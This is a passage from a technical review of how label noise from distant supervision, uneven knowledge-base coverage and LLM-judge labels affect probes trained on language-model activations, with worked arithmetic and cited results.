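Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, can shift towards a topic that is overrepresented in their training data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested ten concepts, comparing balanced training sets with sets that took about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. With grand-mean centring, a method that also relies on averages, the steering score was 0.565 for the balanced set and 0.306 for the skewed one. The skewed set's vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, where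 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583. This was a small test of steering, and the figures are not for plain difference-in-means, so they support the claim that topic imbalance can shift a direction but don't show how large the error would be for a probe.

Better negative examples can remove much of the topic part. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades questions from hospital patients, pairs each question with a higher-grade version on the same topic, so that the topic doesn't indicate the grade. It also keeps each topic within a single set (training, validation or test). The closest equivalent for distant supervision would be to take negatives for "founded" from sentences about other business people and companies instead of from random pairs. An ideal negative would mention McNamee and Elevation Partners without stating that he founded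 the firm, but distant supervision can't identify such sentences because it labels them all positive.

### Labelling the bag instead of the sentence

Riedel and colleagues proposed the weaker assumption that if the database lists a relation between two entities, at least one sentence that mentions both expresses it. The label then applies to the whole "bag" of sentences that mention the pair, and the training procedure has to identify which of them express the relation. Learning from labels on groups of examples is called multi-instance learning.

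Their model has one variable for the relation between the two entities and a yes-or-no variable for each sentence in the bag. Training repeatedly proposes new values for these variables. For a listed pair, a proposal gets full credit if it marks at least one sentence as expressing the relation. For an unlisted pair, each marked sentence counts against the proposal. The managing-director sentence can therefore stay unmarked as long as another sentence in the bag is marked.

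The model was trained on New York Times articles from 2005 and 2006 and tested on articles from 2007. Two annotators judged its 1,000 most confident predictions, and precision was 91%, compared with 87% under the original assumption. The gain was much larger for "founded", where precision in the top 100 rose from 45% to 72%. Most of the original errors for that relation came from phrases like "director of". A third version modelled individual sentences but kept the original assumption, and did worse than the baseline, which suggests that the improvement came from the weaker assumption.

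The weaker assumption doesn't help with a bag of one sentence, because it still requires that sentence to state the fact. This matters for birthplaces, which averaged only 1.5 passages per pair in MacCartney and Potts's data. If 35% of birthplace labels are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that no sentence in a bag states the birthplace is 12% for two sentences and 0.5% for five. Real errors probably cluster, because a newspaper that covers someone's work in their home town will do so repeatedly.

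Surdeanu and colleagues extended the method to pairs with several relations. Each sentence gets one hidden label, which can be "no relation", and training alternates between two steps:

1. Give each sentence the label that best fits both its wording and the relations listed for the pair.
2. Retrain the classifiers on those labels.

The first round starts from ordinary distant supervision labels. A second set of classifiers, one per relation, combines the sentence labels into a decision about the pair. These classifiers can learn that some relations, such as "capital of" and "contained in", tend to occur together, and that others exclude each other.

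#### Applying this to activations

A probe could treat the activations h₁ to hₙ from a bag's n sentences as one example. The simplest version scores every sentence and keeps the highest score:

p(relation | bag) = σ(maxᵢ (w · hᵢ + c))

Here c is the probe's bias. In each training step, only the highest-scoring sentence in the bag changes the weights, so a managing-director sentence has no effect if another sentence scores higher.

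The alternative is to combine the activations first and score the result once. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) describes combining both before and after scoring to detect hallucinations, with the tokens of one response as the bag. Plain averaging is a poor choice when few sentences state the fact, because if one in ten does, the average contains only a tenth of that sentence's signal. A weighted average can favour the more relevant sentences. In *Learning with Noise* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2017), which used a trained network to represent sentences from the New York Times, weighting raised precision from 58.0% to 61.5% when the system had found 10% of the listed facts.

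Surdeanu and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt to probing, because its sentence classifier is already a logistic regression and activations could replace the hand-designed features. The method also splits the training pairs into groups so that no classifier relabels sentences it has just trained on. A probe would need this precaution even more, since it can have enough weights to memorise its own labelling mistakes.

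No published probe seems to treat the sentences about an entity pair as a bag. Multi-instance probes exist for truthfulness, but in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) each bag consists of the tokens of a single statement.

Even if labels apply to bags instead of single sentences, a probe could learn to recognise the entity pair rather than detect whether each sentence states the fact. It could still fit all the bag labels, because the at-least-one rule does not penalise marking too many sentences in a positive bag. Masking the names during training would make the pair harder to recognise.

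### Modelling the errors

A noise transition matrix describes how true labels turn into observed ones. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that distant supervision assigns relation j to a sentence that really expresses relation i. If p is the classifier's predicted distribution over the true relations, then the predicted distribution over the database labels is

o = Tᵀ p

Training compares o, the classifier's prediction of the database label, with the actual label. At test time, the researcher uses p, the classifier's prediction of the relation the sentence states. Suppose that 20% of sentences about where someone works have the label "place of birth". The classifier can then predict in p that a sentence is about work and still account for its "place of birth" label in o.

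Luo and colleagues compute a separate matrix for each sentence or bag. The training data does not mark which labels are wrong, so a poor matrix could treat correct labels as errors. They therefore first train the classifier as if every label were right, then gradually give the matrix more influence. An additional term in the loss initially keeps the matrix close to one that leaves labels unchanged.

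On the New York Times data, adding the matrix to the weighted average raised precision from 61.5% to 67.2% at 10% recall, but lowered it from 45.6% to 44.9% at 30% recall. These scores come from an automatic check against Freebase, so they understate precision. In a separate test on facts about dates, a classifier trained with the matrix on sentences of mixed quality performed about as well as one trained only on the reliable sentences.

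For a probe, p would come from the usual softmax over an activation, or over a combined activation for each bag. The simplest T is a fixed matrix, which a researcher could estimate from a few hundred hand-checked sentences. But a fixed matrix assumes that, among sentences with the same true relation, labelling errors are unrelated to the activation. If so, a difference-in-means probe already has the right direction, and the matrix would mainly correct the probabilities and the cut-off. It wouldn't correct a probe direction that had rotated towards the topic. A matrix that varies with the activation could do so in principle, but it might also absorb the signal the probe is supposed to find.

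No published work seems to have used a transition matrix with a probe on frozen activations. The nearest case is *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), which used a fixed matrix to train a BERT classifier of sentence difficulty.

### Using statistics from the whole corpus

Thousands of labels on the same phrase are much stronger evidence of its meaning than a single label, which reveals little. Su, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Global Relation Embedding for Relation Extraction*, counted how often the grammatical paths for "born in" and "died in" connected pairs of entities that had each relation in the database.

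| Database relation | "born in" | "died in" |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,868 | 14 |
| Nationality | 389 | 20 |
| Place of death | 37 | 352 |

Ordinary distant supervision would use the 37 sentences in the last row as positive examples of "place of death". This label is rare for "born in", at 1.6% of the total for these three relations. The method turns each phrase's counts into proportions and trains a neural network to predict them from the phrase. Combining its scores with those of the best existing system raised precision among the top 1,000 predictions from 83.9% to 89.3%.

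The counts still measure which relations accompany a phrase, not which relation it states. Nationality has a 17% share for "born in" because most people are citizens of the country where they were born. The proportions also add up to 1 for a phrase such as "returned to", which states none of the relations. Counting pairs with no listed relation would fix that.

Activations can't be counted in the same way, since two sentences rarely produce identical vectors. A researcher could instead group the sentences by the phrase that connects the two names, calculate the proportions qᵣ for each group, and use them as the probe's target in place of a single label:

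loss = −Σᵣ qᵣ log pᵣ

Nobody appears to have tried this with activations. Unlike the at-least-one assumption, it can correct a bag of one sentence. If "a managing director at" mostly connects people with companies they did not found, the McNamee sentence gets a low target for "founded" even if it is the only sentence that mentions him and the firm.

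## What happens when the database has gaps, and the gaps are uneven?

When the database lacks a fact, distant supervision labels a sentence stating that fact as "no relation". If the missing facts are a random sample of the true ones, these false negatives lower the scores a probe gives examples but don't change how it ranks them. But real gaps are not random, because databases cover famous people and common relations better than others, so a probe trained on their labels can learn to detect fame.

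### How much is missing

*Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction with an Incomplete Knowledge Base* (Min, Grishman and colleagues, 2013) counted the people in Freebase who had no entry for a given attribute.

| Attribute | People without an entry |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 78.5% |
| Education | 79.2% |
| Employment history | 92.3% |
| Place of birth | 93.8% |
| Places lived | 96.6% |
| Parents | 98.8% |

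These figures don't give the share of wrong labels, because most pairs of entities in a text really are unrelated. To estimate that share, Min and colleagues read every sentence in 200 random unlabelled bags from each of two datasets. In the New York Times dataset of Riedel and colleagues, 8.5% of the bags contained a sentence that stated one of the target relations, which is where the previous section's b = 0.085 comes from. In the dataset of Surdeanu and colleagues, the share was 11.5%. One of the missed sentences there describes Juan Maldacena as a theoretical physicist born in Buenos Aires. Both percentages have a margin of error of about four points.

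Unlabelled bags outnumbered positive ones by 134 to 1 in the first dataset and 37 to 1 in the second, so a false negative rate of about 10% meant about 11 false negatives for every positive bag in the first and 4 in the second. The labels therefore had a recall of at most 8% in the first dataset and 19% in the second. Most researchers train on a random sample of the negatives, which improves the ratio of negatives to positives but not the error rate, since 8.5% of the sample is still mislabelled.

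Wikidata has similar gaps. To build the DocRED dataset, its makers matched 5,053 Wikipedia documents to Wikidata, added suggestions from a trained system, and asked annotators to remove wrong triples and supply missing ones. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, had two experts relabel 96 of the documents from scratch, which took about half an hour per document. The experts' final labels contained 3,308 relations. The automatic suggestions had included 1,167 of these, and the original annotators had added 47.

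*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) corrected 4,053 documents by having people check triples proposed by trained systems. In the documents reserved for evaluation, the average rose from 12.3 triples per document to 34.7, so about 65% had been missing. Simple rules supplied an average of 6.7 of the new triples per document, for example by adding that B is A's sibling wherever A was listed as B's sibling. These counts cover only facts that the documents support, so they don't measure how complete Wikidata is as a whole.

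Gaps make a trained system report too few facts. Tan and colleagues trained the same system on the original and the corrected labels. Its recall on corrected test documents was 32% with the original labels and 69% with the corrected ones, while its precision was about 90% with both.

They also changed 30% of the positive labels in Re-TACRED, a corrected version of TACRED, to "no relation". The system's F-score fell from 90.9 to 68.5. But they changed the test labels too, so some correct answers were counted as mistakes. If the system found the relabelled examples as often as the others, its true precision was about 94%, its recall 72% and its F-score 81, so more than half of the drop came from the scoring. When they left out the "no relation" examples and the system only had to choose among relations, the score fell only from 96.8 to 96.5. A probe that decides whether there is a relation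 is therefore much more affected by gaps in the database than one that decides which relation it is.

### Why random gaps leave the ranking intact

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, analysed the case in which every positive example has the same chance of getting a label. Let y be 1 if a fact is true and s be 1 if the database lists it, and let c be the chance that the database lists a true fact. Assume that it lists no false ones. For an activation h,

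p(s = 1 | h) = p(y = 1 | h) · p(s = 1 | y = 1, h) = c · p(y = 1 | h)

The first step holds because a listed fact must be true, and the second because c is the same for every h. A probe that learns to predict whether a fact is listed therefore gives each example c times the right score. With c = 0.2, a fact that is 90% likely to be true scores 0.18 and one that is 50% likely scores 0.10. The scores rank the examples correctly, but a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all of them, so the correct cut-off is 0.5c, or 0.1.

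To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's scores over labelled positives that it was not trained on. In a simulation with c = 0.2, they got 0.193 from 20 such examples. The method assumes that the input alone is enough to identify these examples as positive. If true and false statements overlap in activation space, the estimate will be too low.

The formula also requires every positive label to be correct. That is a reasonable assumption when probing for whether a fact is true, but when probing for whether a sentence expresses the relation, the labels still include the false positives described in the previous section. Random gaps matter even less for a difference-in-means probe, because random errors shorten the probe's vector without changing its direction.

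Results on DocRED fit this account. When Tan and colleagues trained on a random 10% of the negatives, recall rose from 32% to 52% and precision fell from 92% to 78%. Removing negatives raises the scores a classifier gives to all candidate facts, which has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off.

### Which facts are missing

The relabelled documents also show which facts the database tends to lack. Huang and colleagues called a relation popular if it was among Wikidata's 100 most used properties. The automatic suggestions had included 659 of the 1,615 instances of popular relations (41%), but only 508 of the 1,693 instances of other relations (30%).

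The suggested relations also tended to involve more famous entities than the missing ones. Huang and colleagues measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikidata triples it appears in. The less popular entity in each pair appeared in an average of 85 triples among the suggested relations and 58 among the missing ones. For example, in the document on the actor Michael Imperioli, DocRED connects him to *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but not to *Detroit 1-8-7* or *Mad Dogs*, although the text mentions his part in all four in much the same way.

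Systems trained on DocRED were almost twice as likely to find an instance of a popular relation as an instance of any other relation. This gap is wider than the one in the suggestions, perhaps because popular relations also have more training examples.

None of these studies breaks the gaps down by region, gender or language. Zhong and colleagues found that some answers in T-REx are much more common than others, such as French for native language, which hints at uneven coverage. But this finding describes only the facts that T-REx lists, and measuring coverage would require knowing how many true facts are missing for each group.

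### How a probe learns fame instead of facts

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, replace the constant c with a propensity score e(h), the chance that the database lists a true fact with activation h:

p(s = 1 | h) = e(h) · p(y = 1 | h)

The ranking can now go badly wrong, because a high score may mean either that the fact is probably true or that the database covers such entities well. In an invented example, there are 1,000 pairs of famous entities and 1,000 pairs of obscure ones. In each group, the activation gives strong evidence of a relation for half of the pairs, and 80% of these are related. It gives weak evidence for the other half, and 20% of those are related. The database lists 90% of the true facts about famous entities and 5% of those about obscure ones.

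| Pairs | Number | Related | Listed | Chance of being listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, strong evidence | 500 | 400 | 360 | 72% |
| Famous, weak evidence | 500 | 100 | 90 | 18% |
| Obscure, strong evidence | 500 | 400 | 20 | 4% |
| Obscure, weak evidence | 500 | 100 | 5 | 1% |

A probe that fits these labels well scores each pair by the last column. It ranks famous pairs with a 20% chance of being related above obscure pairs with an 80% chance. Testing it against the same database would hide the problem, as the AUROC of three possible probes shows (0.5 is guessing):

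| What the probe ranks by | AUROC against the database | AUROC against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fame only | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Chance of being listed | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The probe that detects only fame is useless for finding true facts, but when the database supplies the test labels, it scores higher than the probe that reads the evidence. More data would not change this, because these are the exact scores for the population.

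Difference-in-means has the same problem. About 95% of the listed pairs are famous, compared with 36% of the unlisted ones, a gap of 59 points. Strong evidence exists for 80% of the listed pairs and 41% of the unlisted ones, a gap of only 39 points. If the activation encodes fame and evidence as perpendicular directions of equal length, the probe gives fame 1.5 times as much weight as evidence.

Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction*, got conflicting results from a database test and a human test. Their system, which allows for missing entries, did better than an earlier one on sentences that people had labelled. Against held-out Freebase facts, it had roughly double the recall but generally lower precision. They cite an argument by Riedel and others that the Freebase test favours any system that ranks popular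 entities higher, whether or not its predictions are accurate.

### Can a probe read fame from activations?

The shortcut works only if the activations contain information about fame. Brzezinka (2026) tested this in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* with 1,200 real Polish people and places, drawn equally from ten bands of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Logistic probes learned to separate the top three bands from the invented names using activations at the last token of a question such as "Who is …?", before the model began to answer.

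In seven models adapted to Polish, the probe's scores also rose with page views among the real entities. The average rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57, where 1 would mean that scores and page views ranked the entities identically. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models it was at most 0.11, although their probes could still tell real names from invented ones. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 0.19 to 0.36. How closely a probe's scores track fame therefore seems to depend on what the model's training text contained about the entities. A probe trained on database labels might track fame more closely, because separating famous entities from obscure ones would directly improve its fit to those labels.

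Page views are a reasonable substitute for a model's exposure to an entity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models assigned to entities' names. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85.

Models also answer questions about popular entities more accurately. In Brzezinka's study, the 11-billion-parameter version of Bielik, a Polish model, answered 6% of questions correctly in the lowest band and 68% in the highest. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise when Llama 3 8B was given prompts made from Wikidata triples. The model answered correctly for 5% of the least popular subjects and 52% of the most popular.

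Among the small models in *LMEnt* (2025), larger ones did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages of the training text, but hardly better on rarer facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling them. When models like these give a wrong answer about an obscure entity, it is weak evidence that they don't encode the fact.

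#### Familiarity and truth

A detector that responds to familiarity will classify familiar falsehoods as true. Cheang and colleagues divided Llama's wrong answers by how much the output changed when they blocked attention from the subject's name. A large change meant the model was relying on something it associated with the subject, as it might if it gave Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, where he lived for years. Existing detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors.

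Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. The way they sorted the errors exaggerates the contrast, because they grouped the errors whose processing most resembled that of correct answers as "associated" errors. But these errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers in the top popularity band and 1% in the bottom one. Fame is therefore a poor guide to truth for popular subjects, where a probe that had learned fame would be most confident.

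*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) offers weaker evidence that familiarity affects truth probes. On two of three datasets, a probe often retracted more verdicts after perturbations based on unfamiliar synthetic statements than after perturbations based on familiar fictional ones. The retraction rate was almost always below 10%.

Even if the database is complete, labels made by grading a model's answers can also correlate with fame, because the model is right more often about popular subjects. Gekhman and colleagues removed this correlation by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Statements written from triples mostly avoid it too, since the true and false versions have the same subject. But their subjects still have to be in the database, so high accuracy on such statements may not hold for obscure entities.

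### Ways to correct for uneven gaps

#### Sampling by popularity

Bekker and colleagues point out that if the chance of being listed depends only on a few known attributes, a researcher can split the data into groups within which that chance is constant. Elkan and Noto's result then applies inside each group. In the invented example, the probe ranks pairs correctly within the famous group and within the obscure group, and ranking errors occur only between pairs from different groups.

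A researcher who wants to train a single probe can choose negatives so that 95% of them are famous, the same share as among the positives. Fame then no longer predicts the label, so a difference-in-means probe gives it no weight. The gap for strong evidence grows from 39 to 53 points.

Balancing can't create missing examples, though. The obscure group has only 25 listed pairs, and the balanced sample is still almost entirely about famous entities. Page views also match some models' exposure to entities much better than others', so some of the fame signal may remain. Finer groups soon become too small to use, since ten popularity bands, 16 relations and five languages would make 800 groups.

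#### Quotas for each relation

Taking the same number of examples from every relation keeps the largest relations from dominating the way location-contains did in Mintz and colleagues' predictions. Even in Tan and colleagues' carefully corrected version of DocRED, ten of the 96 relations account for about 60% of the triples, and systems trained on it scored roughly 6 to 10 points higher on those ten than on the rest.

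A quota does not correct skew within a relation. Only 1.2% of the people in Freebase had a listed parent, so any quota of parent facts would have to come from that 1.2%, who are unlikely to be typical. Quotas also change how common each relation is in training, so the probe's cut-offs need adjusting before it is used on ordinary text.

#### Treating unlisted pairs as unknown

A simple rule is to label a pair negative only if the database lists a different object for the same subject and relation. Hubble and Chicago are a negative pair for "place of birth" because the database lists Marshfield, but a person with no listed birthplace provides no negative pairs. The rule also makes a subject's fame less useful to the probe, because every subject in both classes has an entry for the relation. Min and colleagues argue that the rule fails when a relation can have several correct objects, such as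 places lived.

People can check the negatives instead, though distant supervision was supposed to make such checking unnecessary. Huang and colleagues trained a system using as negatives only the relations that DocRED's annotators had explicitly rejected. It found more of the unpopular relations, and its recall depended much less on how popular the entities were.

Elkan and Noto's alternative is to use each unlisted example twice, once as a positive with weight q and once as a negative with weight 1 − q. If g is the original classifier's score for the example,

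q = ((1 − c) / c) · (g / (1 − g))

With c = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the example counts as 44% positive.

To correct for uneven gaps, Bekker and colleagues reweight the listed examples. A listed example with propensity e counts as 1/e positives, and a copy labeled negative gets a weight of 1 − 1/e, which is below zero, to cancel the false negatives that the example represents. With e = 0.05, each listed pair counts as 20 positives and −19 negatives. The 25 listed obscure pairs then represent all 500 true ones, so a few unusual pairs could strongly affect the probe. If the researcher wrongly set e at 0.10, the 25 pairs would represent only 250.

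The propensity is also hard to learn from the data. An unlisted pair may be unrelated, or the database may have missed it, and the two cases can't be told apart if any example can have any propensity. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on fewer attributes than the classifier uses. An activation mixes fame with everything else the model has computed, so it is better to measure fame separately, for instance with page views. Even this fails if listing depends on something nobody recorded. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes modelling the data as impossible in that case.

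Ritter and colleagues built a simple version of this idea into their system. The system incurs a penalty when it extracts a fact that Freebase lacks, and the penalty is proportional to how often the less common of the two entities appears in Freebase. The penalty is large for a new fact about Barack Obama, because Freebase probably already has the true facts about him, and small for a new fact about Donald Parry, a rugby league player of the 1980s.

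On the human-labelled sentences, fixed penalties increased the area under the precision-recall curve by 17% over the earlier system, and penalties that varied with the entities and relations increased it by 27%. This is good evidence that modelling the database's coverage helps to extract relations from text, but the classifier used words and grammar as its input. A probe on activations can more easily detect how famous an entity is, so it may need a stronger correction.

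## How much label noise can a probe tolerate, and do other labels do better?

One detector trained on activations performed almost as well after researchers flipped 20% of its training labels at random. Database errors are not random, so we can't assume that a probe trained with distant supervision would tolerate them as well. In three studies that used a language model to check answers, between 75% and 94% of the labels were correct. The labels were most accurate when the model had a reference answer to compare with.

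### Random flips

In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to detect wrong answers from Llama 3 8B. For each answer token, the network receives Llama's activation at one middle layer and two measures of Llama's confidence. To test the network's tolerance of label noise, they flipped some of the training labels for SQuAD questions, which Llama had answered without seeing the relevant passage.

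| Labels flipped | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.827 | (one run) |
| 5% | 0.818 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.824 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.791 | 0.025 |

The losses at up to 20% noise are no larger than the variation between runs at 5%. The drop at 30% is clearer, but its size is uncertain because the three runs varied a lot.

A difference-in-means probe should show a similar pattern, since random errors shorten its direction without turning it. If the classes are balanced and a fraction f of the labels flip, the direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f. The probe then needs 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. A probe trained on many thousands of examples can easily tolerate 20% noise. With only 200 examples and the same noise, it would do about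 as well as a probe trained on 72 correctly labeled examples.

The labels in the 0% row also contain errors. Llama 3 produced them by grading its own answers, and in a separate check people disagreed with 6% of its grades. If that rate applies here, flipping 20% of the training labels leaves about 24% of them wrong.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests a wider range of label noise, with 11 levels from 0% to 50%. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each remaining number stands for one recognisable feature. Adding probes trained on these lists to the available methods brought no average improvement when labels were wrong, scarce or unbalanced, though such probes might have been expected to cope better with wrong labels than probes on the activations themselves.

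The validation labels used to choose among methods in the experiment also contained errors. A researcher who chooses a probe's layer using a database-labelled development set has the same problem. Random errors narrow the gaps between layers but on average don't change their order. Systematic errors can favour the layer that best predicts them.

### Why database errors do more harm

If fewer than half of the labels flip at random, the correct label is still more common for every kind of sentence. Nothing in the activation predicts which labels flipped, so the errors average out as the data grows.

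Database errors vary with topic and fame, which a probe can often detect from the activation. They can also make up most of the positive labels for one relation while the overall error rate stays low. The basic aligner in T-REx was wrong only 12% of the time, a rate at which the SQuAD detector's performance barely dropped. But for shared borders it was right 14% of the time, so a probe for that relation would be trained on about six wrong positives for every correct one.

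Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared random errors with more realistic ones. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about supplied documents. Several annotators judged whether each answer was faithful to its documents. Chen and colleagues then made four noisy versions of these labels:

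- **Model verdicts:** a language model's judgements replace the human labels.
- **Dissenting worker:** one annotator's labels replace the final ones wherever the two differ, with more annotators added if necessary to reach the intended error rate.
- **Dissenting label:** labels from annotators who disagreed with the majority replace some of the final labels at random.
- **Random flip:** labels change at random.

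They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each version and tested it on the clean labels.

| Training labels | F-score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Model verdicts | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flip | 0.631 | 73.2% |

Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that structured errors hinder detection significantly, unlike random ones, but when they discuss these results they report no significant difference between the two. The F-scores support the second statement, since all four noisy versions fall within about one point of each other. Accuracy fell only with the structured errors, by 2.6 to 4.3 points, but the paper gives no margins of error for the scores. The error rates may also differ between versions, because Chen and colleagues give 15% for all four but also report that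 the model's verdicts were only 74.9% accurate.

This is weak evidence about database errors. Annotators tend to make mistakes on difficult answers, not on answers about a particular topic or obscure people, and fine-tuning a language model is different from training a probe on frozen activations. A 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, may be a closer precedent. It found that BERT was robust to random label errors in text classification but vulnerable to errors from automatic labelling.

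None of these experiments makes the label errors depend on topic or fame. A direct test would start from hand-checked sentences, change positive labels to negative more often for entities with few page views, and retrain the probe. Testing it on the original labels, alongside a probe trained with the same number of random flips, would show how much the pattern of errors matters.

### What noisy test labels hide

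A probe can be good even if some of its training labels were wrong, but a test set with the same errors won't show how good it is. Suppose that half of a test set has positive database labels and half has negative ones. With the error rates found in New York Times text, 31% of the positives and 8.5% of the negatives are wrong. A perfect probe would then agree with the labels on

(0.69 + 0.915) / 2 = 0.8025

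or about 80% of the sentences.

Less accurate probes lose fewer points. Let a again be the share of positive labels that are correct and b the share of negative labels that are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the activation once the true class is known,

measured accuracy = 0.5 + (a − b)(true accuracy − 0.5)

where true accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracies on the two real classes. Here a − b is 0.605, so a probe with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and one with 80% scores 68%. A real gap of ten points looks like six. The same formula holds for AUROC.

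About 20% of the labels in this test set are wrong, so a perfect probe would score about 80%, and a higher score would be a warning sign. A probe that scored 90% would have to agree with at least half of the wrong labels, which it might do by recognising entity pairs that the database lists. A researcher who compared only the scores would choose that probe over the perfect one.

TRIVIA+ provides a real example of a misleading test. One detector was a language model given instructions and three worked examples. It was 73.8% accurate on the clean labels and 65.6% accurate after 15% of them were flipped at random, close to the 67% that simple arithmetic predicts. When the test labels were instead a language model's verdicts, produced with the same basic instructions, the detector's accuracy rose to 93.0%. The detector and the labels shared many mistakes, which the test counted as correct.

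### How large a clean test set should be

A clean test set avoids these problems, and it can be much smaller than the training set. To measure an accuracy of about p with a 95% margin of error of m, the number of independent examples needed is roughly

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within five percentage points takes 246 sentences, to within three points takes 683, and to within one point takes 6,147. About 700 sentences are enough for a useful overall figure, but measuring each of five relations equally well would take five times as many.

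Comparing two probes on the same sentences requires a smaller sample, because only sentences that exactly one probe gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If those make up 10% of the total, about 430 sentences give a margin of error of three percentage points.

The sentences also have to include the difficult cases. If people check 350 positives and 350 negatives from the New York Times matches, they should find about 108 positives that don't state the relation and 30 negatives that do. The 108 are especially useful because they test whether the probe responds to what the sentence states or only to the entity pair. But they are too few for a precise figure, since an accuracy of 80% on them would have a margin of about 7.5 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 246 such sentences, which means reading about 800 database positives.

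Human annotators also make mistakes. After two rounds of training, the TRIVIA+ annotators were individually about 77% accurate, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time. Deciding whether one sentence states a birthplace should be much easier than checking an answer against documents that average 9,300 characters. Several people should still label each sentence, because any remaining label errors limit the measured score, as database errors do.

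### Language models as judges

In this field, a judge is a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it is correct or supported. How well it does this depends on the material it receives.

Tong and colleagues had the model that wrote the answers judge each one three times and took the majority verdict. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and, where there was one, the passage. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 94.0% of 284 answers. The annotators had already removed 16 ambiguous answers. If the judge had got half of those right, agreement across all 300 would be about 92%.

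The labels were good enough to train a useful detector. Against the human labels, the network had an AUROC of 0.874, and a logistic regression on the same kinds of signal had 0.835.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, used a different model, GLM-5.1, as a judge to check answers about news events against short reference texts. The judge also marked the unsupported words, which gave every token a label. One person checked 200 whole answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 86.5% of them.

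The 74.9% on TRIVIA+ came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged from long documents without a reference answer. The examples were also harder than usual, because Chen and colleagues chose questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The judge was about as accurate as a single trained annotator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

The factor a − b allows a rough comparison between these labels and database matches. The last column gives the number of examples needed to replace one correctly labelled example, assuming random errors and a difference-in-means probe.

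| Source of labels | Wrong labels | a − b | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a reference answer (Tong and colleagues) | 6% | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Judge with a short reference text (Fonseca and colleagues) | 13.5% | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| Database match in news text | 31% of positives, 8.5% of negatives | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Judge with long documents (Chen and colleagues) | 25% | 0.48 | 4.3 |
| Overlap with the reference text (Fonseca and colleagues) | 40.5% | 0.19 | 28 |

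The error rates in the table are not enough on their own to justify abandoning the database. If all the errors were random, distant supervision would need about twice as many examples as the best judge, but looking up a triple takes far less than half the compute of running a language model. Because the tasks differ, the table can't show which method would label a given dataset best.

The reason to use a judge is instead the kind of errors it makes. A judge can assess whether a matched sentence states the relation, which database matching does not do. Its errors are therefore less likely to depend on which pairs are in the database. However, they may depend on the judge's own beliefs, especially if the same model wrote the answer and has the same misconception when judging it.

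Accurate labels don't remove every shortcut either. Fonseca and colleagues had each model answer the training questions twice, once with the reference text and once without. For Gemma 4, the judge labelled 85.4% of answers as hallucinated without the text, but only 13.3% with it. A classifier that detected only whether the prompt contained the text would match 86% of the training labels. Their main test set mixes the two kinds of answer in the same way, so this shortcut may account for part of their best classifier's AUROC of 0.938 there. The problem resembles that of fame in database labels and has a similar remedy, which is to compare right and wrong answers given under the same conditions.

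### Combining several weak signals

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) labelled answers from Llama 2 7B in two ways. The first method accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer word for word or was similar enough to one in meaning, but accepted only a refusal if the passage didn't answer the question. The second used Mistral 7B as a judge.

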